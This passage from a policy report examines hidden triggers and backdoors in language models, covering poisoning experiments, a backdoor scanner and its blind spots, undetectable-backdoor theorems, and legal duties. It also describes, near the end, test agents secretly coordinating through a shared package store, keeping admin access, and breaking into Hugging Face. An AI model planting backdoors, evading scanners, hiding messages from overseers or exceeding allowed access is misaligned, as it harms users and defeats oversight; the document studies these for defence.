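The finding meets the first and third conditions, since the behaviour depends on a word unrelated to the task and a developer could easily put the vulnerable code into use. It very probably meets the second too, since CrowdStrike had to discover the effect by experiment. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have a hidden trigger, but nobody has shown that it has a backdoor. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese values may have taught it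 negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the result alongside Grok. The title suggests obedience, which the experiment cannot establish for the code, although the description fits the refusals better.

A rule that applied only to deliberately planted triggers would probably not cover this case, and an investigator would need DeepSeek's training records to find out whether the trigger was planted. The company whose payment system has a security hole faces the same immediate risk whatever the cause.

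### How few documents can plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. Much of that data comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models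 saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. When Souly and colleagues trained existing models further, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

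More than 250 examples may be needed to teach a model a behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, or to plant a backdoor in a larger model. The largest model in the experiment was about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek-R1. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally do before release. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

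There is at least one reported case outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's files without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. It relies on what Microsoft calls three signatures of a backdoored model:

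- The trigger changes how the model processes the prompt. The words of the trigger draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. On a chart of these connections the result looks like two separate triangles. The answers also become less random.
- The model has memorized its poisoned training examples unusually well and will often reproduce them, including the trigger.
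- The trigger is fuzzy, so part of it, or a slightly altered version, often works too.

The scanner first sends the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model tends to produce text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then adds each fragment to ordinary questions and scores it on how the model processes the fragment and how much the answers change. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

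Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) | 5 |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) | 1 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models. In most of the missed cases, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring fragments or scored too low to reach the final ten. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner produced a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, which was enough to show that something was wrong with the model. The scanner also detected more of the fixed-phrase backdoors than two earlier methods, although its own developers ran the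 comparison.

These error rates are uncertain because so few models were tested. With six insecure-code models, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms in a large public library of models. Suppose the library has 10,000 models and ten are backdoored. If the scanner catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, its users will have to investigate about 109 alarms to find the nine backdoors.

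Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It can miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker might adapt. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

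The final step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. If a shopping assistant had a backdoor that made it favour one brand, the scanner might list the right trigger among its candidates and still not flag it, because neither measure covers brand preference.

Other researchers have found mixed support for the three signatures. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) confirms that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger usually had no effect, so fuzziness seems to depend on the model and on how it learned the behaviour. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, a single piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, while another model family was much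 less sensitive.

The memorization signature did worse in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), where the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers had the model produce 512 texts without asking it a question, and only one was related to the trigger. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers used a single setting, so this did not test the complete scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic or attitude leaves less for a scanner to find.

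### How much the searcher already knows

Searches tend to succeed when the searcher has access to the model's internal workings or already knows part of the answer. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made two small models switch from English to French or German. They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into features people can study one at a time. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers could compare the two kinds of prompt because they already had the triggers, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

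In a more realistic task, Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor made the model do and tried to work out which circumstance set it off. Their methods found the trigger in deliberately simple models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger cannot succeed when a poisoned model misbehaves without a specific one.

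In 2025, Anthropic used an auditing game to test how different kinds of access affect an audit. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with varying access to the model tried to identify it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that examined the model's internal features could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking.

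In their own experiments on secret loyalties, Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits detected nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

Finding a hidden trigger is not easy, even with complete access to a model's weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* is a participant's account of a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which published three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. Participants had all the weights and could inspect the models' internal activity. The participant and a friend began by sending the models many different random prompts, which the account lists among the approaches that didn't quite work.

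### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors would stay hidden however much ordinary testing improved. The failures described above might still be due to immature methods.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it held back. But a dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

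The first theorem applies to black-box testing. For any classifier, there is a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by sending it inputs. Even with access to both versions, the tester could not find a single input on which they differ, because doing so would amount to forging a digital signature. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is not a very demanding assumption, since banks and software companies already rely on it. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every input.

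The second theorem is narrower and covers white-box testing, in which the tester can also see the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof also depends on the assumption that particular mathematical problems, some related to modern cryptography, are too hard to solve efficiently.

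Goldwasser and colleagues proved both theorems for classifiers, so the white-box theorem does not settle whether a backdoor in a large language model could stay hidden from someone who has the weights. The theorems are also consistent with Microsoft's results, because the scanner looks for traces left by poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable. Their theorems concern a dishonest trainer, who has much more control than someone who can only publish documents on the web.

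The black-box theorem is still a strong argument against certifying an untrusted company's model from its answers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. A customer could ask for a mathematical proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure. This would add a lot of computation, and it suits a customer who is only renting computers better than one who is also paying for expertise. The customer could instead add random noise to every input, which might disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. But she would have to know roughly how large those changes are, and a dishonest company that knew about the noise could prepare for it.

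### What a clean test result supports

Simple arithmetic limits what random tests can find, even if nobody has tried to deceive the tester. Suppose one prompt in a million sets off a harmful behaviour. The probability that a tester meets it at least once in *n* random prompts is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 prompts, this is about 1%. To have a 95% chance, she would need about 3 million:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999999) ≈ 3,000,000

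A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would meet the same behaviour about 100 times a day.

If *n* random prompts produce no harmful answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean answers, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which on the same service would still allow up to 30,000 harmful answers a day. Reading samples of the training data can also miss rare poisoned documents. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 random passages, each as long as a typical poisoned document, would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

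The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble real use and the tester recognizes the behaviour. Insecure code, for instance, can look normal. The bound also doesn't limit the risk from an attacker who knows the trigger, since he can use it whenever he likes, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. If a trigger consists of five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possible combinations, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about a billion years. If the first three tokens alone were enough to activate the backdoor, the search would take about a year.

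Targeted tests are much more efficient. CrowdStrike needed only 250 answers per setting because it already had a good idea which words to try, and it acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. A clean result from such a test is good evidence about the words tested, but very weak evidence about any others.

If a company tests a model on 10,000 prompts drawn from last month's traffic and finds no harmful answers, it can honestly report that result for a named snapshot and system prompt. It can add that the rate of harmful answers in such traffic is probably below 3 in 10,000, but not that the model contains no hidden trigger. If the system prompt or a filter changed the following week, the result would apply only to the earlier system.

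A clean scan is somewhat stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor when the searcher has the weights. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, and the scanner detects 87% of them, as it did across all 47 backdoored models. If it raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. A clean result would not change the probability of a kind of trigger that the scanner cannot detect, and a secret loyalty might be one.

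## Which legal duties reach hidden triggers

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three US state laws on frontier models have a rule specifically about hidden triggers. Other duties can still apply, and most depend on who knows about the trigger. A provider that knows and says nothing may be deceiving its customers or a regulator. If an outsider or a rogue employee planted the trigger, the provider may have failed to protect its model. If nobody knows about the trigger, it will probably stay hidden unless a rule requires a company to look for it.

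### When the provider knows

A shopping assistant might compare products fairly except when asked about coffee machines, where a line in its system prompt makes it favour a brand that paid the provider. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. If the provider advertises impartial comparisons, that claim is deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

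Silence is harder to classify. International Harvester had known for years that its gasoline tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the cap, and it had not warned owners properly. In 1984 the FTC decided that this was not deceptive, because the company had said nothing, but that it was unfair. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid a trigger they don't know about. A small loss to each of a million coffee drinkers could count as substantial. The FTC would find it harder to act against an assistant that quietly favoured a political party, since it usually looks for financial loss or danger to health and safety. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks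 it.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly missed a backdoor would probably not be liable. A large developer that says its safeguards are always active, while knowing that a secret code turns them off for questions about biological weapons, could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law would not cover a trigger that could cause only smaller harms, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

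In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, up to the same maximum as for other breaches. For high-risk systems, misleading a national authority can bring a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Both rules apply only once an authority has asked for information, and an authority that suspects nothing is unlikely to ask about a specific trigger. However, it could routinely ask every provider to list the conditions under which its safeguards are weaker. A provider that left out a trigger it knew about would then have given an incomplete answer.

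The AI Act also prohibits purposefully deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions. The prohibition doesn't depend on a request, but it applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Proof is the main difficulty with all these rules, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal what the company knew. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice called current whistleblower protection limited and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which it did in November 2025. Their statement was published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code. The Code itself lists protection from retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

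### When someone else planted it

The clearest EU rule on poisoning is Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems and doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components.

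A vendor that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model would therefore have to consider whether the model was already poisoned. The vendor could argue that a thorough search was not "appropriate", since no available method finds triggers reliably. There is also some doubt about whether "third parties" includes employees, because an engineer who plants a backdoor in his employer's model is unauthorised but not obviously a third party.

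Article 55(1)(d) already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify which attacks they must prepare for. The Act's recitals mention leaks, theft, unauthorised access and cyberattacks generally. Signatories of the Code of Practice look to Commitment 6 for the details.

### Whether Commitment 6 covers tampering

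Commitment 6 requires enough security to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft acceptable. It does not mention tampering, but it would cover an intruder who changes the weights, because he must first gain access. It fits less well when an engineer misuses access that the company gave him. It also fits less well when the attacker never touches the company's computers, as when someone publishes poisoned documents that the company later collects from the web.

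The Code's appendix on security measures fills part of this gap by covering tampering, which the text of Commitment 6 does not mention. Appendix 4.4, on insider threats, requires signatories to reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use" by checking training data for signs of tampering. They must also run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another only if it achieves the same objective.

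The coverage is still thin. Checking the data would not reveal an edit made directly to the weights or the serving software. The Code also doesn't say how thorough the check must be, and Banerjee and Aarne show how much this matters. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, would be enough to plant a backdoor, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker would need 1,000 times as much:

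287,000 × 1,000 = 287 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of the training text

This comes to about 250,000 documents, which is a lot of work for one person but perhaps not for an intelligence service. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough for a model this large. On the other hand, the calculation assumes the filter never removes harmless text, and a filter that caught 99.9% of the poisoned documents would probably remove a good deal of harmless text too.

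The exemption is a more serious problem. Commitment 6, including its check for sabotage, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes much less sense for tampering, because a company's small, cheap model may have 100 million users, and an attacker who wants to influence them or insert security holes into their programs doesn't need it to be the best model available.

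Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality, which keeps information secret, from integrity, which keeps a system free from unauthorised changes. This distinction helps to explain the mistake in the Code, whose drafters based the exemption on confidentiality but applied it to integrity as well. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so the AI Office could still argue that an exempt model needs adequate protection against tampering. A signatory would reply that it had followed the Code, which exists to show providers how to comply.

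California's SB 53 is more explicit. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification, as well as transfer, by insiders or outsiders. Developers choose the measures, but the law does not exempt weaker frontier models.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Jones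 Day (2026), the reporting duty also covers products already on the market before the other rules apply.

Whether a hosted model is covered depends on how people reach it. Addleshaw Goddard explain that under the Commission's final guidance, an app that a user installs on her phone is a product, while a web application that she uses only through a browser is not, unless it supports such a product. Software on a server belongs to the product if the app needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or commissioned it to its own specifications. This gives different results for what may be the same model:

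- A company offers its own chatbot through a phone app. The app is a product, and the model on the company's servers is very probably part of it.
- Another company offers its chatbot only through a browser. The Act doesn't cover the chatbot or the model.
- An airline's app uses a model hosted by someone else. The model is probably a third-party component, so the airline must consider the risks it brings but is not responsible for it as part of its own product.

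The third result follows from a similar example in the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026), in which a bank adds another company's support chat to its app. Under the draft, a major change to such a service is not a substantial modification of the app. The Commission only encourages manufacturers to make sure their suppliers tell them about changes, so an undisclosed change by the model's provider does not necessarily breach anything.

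Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that software running remotely is usually outside the Act. This matters less for the big chatbot companies, nearly all of which have phone apps, than for a company that sells access to its model only through an API. It is also unclear whether the Act covers downloadable models, because it defines software as computer code, and a file of weights is a long list of numbers that does nothing until a program uses it.

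Even for a covered product, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities does not reach a hidden trigger that no one has used. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an unofficial reprint of the Act, defines such a vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1 would not count either, because no attacker was exploiting the model.

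The second category, severe incidents, may be more useful because it includes events that could lead to malicious code getting into the product or a user's systems (Springlex, 2024). If an intruder poisoned a coding assistant so that it put spyware into customers' programs, the manufacturer would probably have to report the incident even before a customer suffered any harm. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would have to report it if the assistant wrote only careless-looking code with security holes. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, so for now companies have to decide such questions themselves.

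### When nobody knows

The rules for models with systemic risk come closest to imposing a duty to search for hidden triggers. Article 55 requires providers to test these models adversarially, by trying to make them misbehave. Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, signatories must also include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". They must try to prevent a model from deceiving its testers. The testers should get access to the model's internal activity and relevant training data where appropriate, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. These conditions are much better for finding a trigger than those of a black-box test.

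The search covers only systemic risks, however. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A signatory should therefore look for a phrase that makes its model explain how to build one of these weapons. A model's secret loyalty to a politician might count as harmful manipulation. A trigger that makes a model give lower ratings to members of one trade union would almost certainly not count as a systemic risk. Reviewing training data for poisoning also appears in Measure 3.1, but there it is one of several methods that a signatory may choose.

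The high-risk rules will cover the union example better. From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment tool must examine its training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights, including the right to join a union. But if the bias came from a general-purpose model that the tool is built on, the provider may never have seen the data that caused it. The provider would then have to test the tool for bias instead, and might not think to include unions in the tests.

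The Cyber Resilience Act will require regular security tests of covered products from the same month. Orrick notes that manufacturers must regularly consider whether new threats call for new tests, and cannot just repeat the old ones. If researchers published a new way to poison coding assistants, the maker of such an assistant would have to consider testing for it. This duty helps with known types of attack, but it gives a manufacturer no particular reason to test for one that nobody has described.

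US law has no equivalent general duty. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfair practices, partly because the company had not tested the accuracy of a facial recognition system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The case suggests that a company may have to test for foreseeable harm before using AI on the public. But Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether it does, and wrong matches are much easier to foresee than an unknown trigger.

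A company can comply with all these duties and still miss a trigger, because the duties require reasonable or state-of-the-art effort, and the best current methods cannot rule out one that is well hidden.

### The law on emissions defeat devices

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To get a car approved in the United States, a manufacturer must list every "auxiliary emission control device" and explain why each one is needed. These devices include any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and changes how the emission controls work. A device is an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions expected in normal use, unless an exception applies, such as when the device is needed to prevent engine damage. The definition depends on what the device does, so regulators don't have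 to prove that the manufacturer intended to cheat.

Volkswagen broke these rules with software that recognised laboratory tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The emission controls worked properly in the laboratory, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess in 2013 by driving cars fitted with portable equipment, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The EU then tightened its own requirement that manufacturers declare such devices, and made road tests part of the approval of new models from September 2017.

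Parts of this approach would work for AI:

| Rule for cars | Possible rule for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every device that changes emission control | Declare every instruction, setting or type of account that changes safety behaviour in particular conditions | A provider can list what its staff wrote, but not what the model learned without their knowledge |
| No device that weakens the controls without an accepted reason | No trigger that weakens safeguards or favours someone without an accepted reason | Emissions have legal limits, whereas most chatbot behaviour has no agreed standard |
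| Test cars on the road | Test AI systems through ordinary accounts, without warning the provider | A road test measures a few known gases, but a tester of AI has to guess which behaviour to measure |

The duty to declare did not reveal Volkswagen's software, because Volkswagen left it out of its declaration. The duty did make the case against the company simpler, since failing to declare the software was itself a violation. A similar duty for AI would help most where someone has written the trigger down, as with the coffee-machine instruction or a vendor's secret service code. A provider that left such a trigger out of its declaration could not later claim that it had merely chosen not to advertise the feature.

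The comparison with emissions software is much weaker for learned behaviour. After the Volkswagen scandal became public, researchers in Bochum and San Diego extracted the engine software and traced the code that recognised the test. Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way, even with access to all of them. A provider could declare only the triggers it knew about, and a ban on undeclared triggers would punish some providers for triggers they had no reliable way to find.

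Road testing is a better example to follow because the West Virginia researchers didn't need the code. They knew which gas to measure and how much the law allowed. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 was similar, but it measured the share of vulnerable code instead of nitrogen oxides. A regulator could run such tests regularly for a few important behaviours, but it would still miss triggers it didn't think to try.

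### Government purchasing terms

A large customer can demand by contract what the law doesn't require. In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under one of them, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In effect, this prohibits one kind of hidden trigger in models sold to the federal government. It doesn't cover unintended bias, and an agency would need evidence of intent to enforce it.

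The White House budget office issued two memoranda on how agencies should buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, recommends contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, implements the executive order and tells agencies to obtain basic documentation about the models they buy. An agency that received both the notice and the documentation would know more about announced changes than most private customers do, but neither memorandum requires anyone to search for hidden triggers.

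The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a stricter clause in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it covered where AI systems come from and how changes to them are managed, and would have overridden a vendor's ordinary commercial terms. It would also have banned foreign AI systems and components. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Jenner & Block warned contractors that the ban could include foreign open-source components.

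A rule based on a model's country of origin is easy to apply, since an agency could exclude DeepSeek-R1 without finding out why it writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. But origin is poor evidence of whether a model has hidden triggers. An American model would satisfy the rule even if it was trained on poisoned text from the public web or an American employee had sabotaged it.

The GSA published a revised version of its proposed AI contract clause on 17 June after strong objections from industry (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a clause on safeguarding data in large language models, rather than AI systems in general. Separate terms would bind the model's developer, the company operating the system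 and the company integrating it, among others (Holland & Knight, 2026). This could help with hidden triggers, because a prime contractor often has no direct contract with the company that trained the model. The revision exempts purchases where the language model is only incidental, and Holland & Knight expect contractors to test the limits of that exemption. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

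### Proposals for protecting AI integrity

Banerjee and Aarne argue that the US government should take a larger role because market pressure is unlikely to produce enough research and engineering on integrity. Companies have good reason to prevent outages, which cost them money immediately, but customers may never notice a backdoor.

The first proposal is for the government to lead test attacks on AI companies, with their consent. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and weights. Separately, specialist security firms would assume that an attacker had already got in, and the firms would try to poison a model. They would do this on a copy of the training process, because attacking a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked US military networks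 with publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. From the third year, taking part could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

The second proposal is a set of voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with levels based on the attacker's resources:

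| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states, in their most important operations | About 1,000 | Nearly $1 billion |

The standards would cover records of where training data came from, approval of important changes by more than one person, and regular checks that the deployed weights match a signed hash. They would also let users verify which model and system prompt they are using. These measures would make it harder to secretly alter a finished model and would also help with undisclosed changes. They would not detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company signed them.

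Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. If one company found poisoned text in a public code repository, the others could remove it before their next training run. Competition law may make companies hesitant to share such details, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for companies that do. They also propose government research programmes on detecting backdoors, securing infrastructure and safely using models that may be compromised.

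An obvious objection to voluntary measures is that companies can choose not to search. A company that suspects a weakness has the most to lose from an exercise that could expose it, and the companies that volunteer first may well be the ones with the best security. Banerjee and Aarne's own argument about market incentives supports this objection. They partly answer it by proposing compulsory exercises for large contractors and standards that agencies could use as a benchmark when buying AI. They prefer voluntary standards because companies can choose protection that suits their risks, and because strict rules could slow development.

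Even if the exercises were compulsory, they would not search the models people use for backdoors. The security firms would test a company's defences by planting backdoors in test copies and seeing whether the company noticed. If it found nine of ten, a clean result from its own search would be much stronger evidence that its model is clean than it is now, at least for backdoors of the kinds tested. Banerjee and Aarne want the detailed results to be classified, so customers and outside researchers would not learn how well a company did.

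## What unexplained persistence means, and which rules require something to end

A company that finds a backdoor still has to remove it, and retraining the model may not be enough. Something that should have ended can also show signs of continuing in more ordinary situations, such as after a user deletes a conversation or a provider retires an old model.

No statute uses the term "unexplained persistence". It covers four things that the law treats separately:

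- a behaviour that continues after retraining or another fix
- information that outlasts its deletion or turns up in a session where it doesn't belong
- an agent's running process, copy or access that continues after its task ends
- a model version that someone still serves after its withdrawal

Persistence here means that something continues past the point when it should have ended, such as a deletion request or a retirement date. It is unexplained only until someone establishes the reason. For example, a deleted chat that survives in a backup for three weeks is persistent but explained if the company's privacy notice states that backups last 30 days.

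### Behaviour after retraining

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. Later results are more mixed. Anthropic researchers reported within months that a simple test of these models' internal activity could usually detect when one was about to misbehave. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that responded to news from after the model's training period. Safety training worked much better against these than against simple trigger phrases, although the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. Souly and colleagues found that further training slowly weakened a backdoor, which also suggests that persistence depends on the trigger and the training.

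In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves. The results show that a planted behaviour can survive retraining, but they do not show that a behaviour was probably planted just because it survives.

### Information from another person's session

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation four days later. The same fault may have exposed the payment details, including the last four digits of a card number, of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

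ChatGPT kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and its servers shared a pool of connections to that cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before the reply arrived, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually the reply was the wrong kind of data and the user got an error message. If it was the right kind, the software accepted it even when it contained another user's information. A change to OpenAI's servers that morning had caused many more cancellations than usual.

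A fault in an open-source library that connected the servers to the cache let users see the titles of strangers' conversations. A user who saw one might reasonably have thought that the model had memorized other people's chats, but retraining the model would have made no difference.

### Access that agents kept

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. But they could all fetch software from an internal package store called Artifactory, and many used the same credentials.

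OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, when an agent left a note in the store requesting a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What continued, or what agents shared | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Notes and requests on the first message board | An internal OpenAI team saw the board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May |
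| 26 June to 4 July | Administrator access, an account that an agent had created, and plugins that ran agents' commands | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The same access, until OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials | OpenAI's monitoring, after heavy use had made the store unavailable |
| 8 to 13 July | A new message board, and credentials for Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed a security incident on 16 July |
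| 19 July | Key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store's cache | OpenAI's monitoring, which led OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 29 July | A little-used version of the model, after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down | OpenAI |

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. They put their messages in folder names instead of writing notes in files. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.
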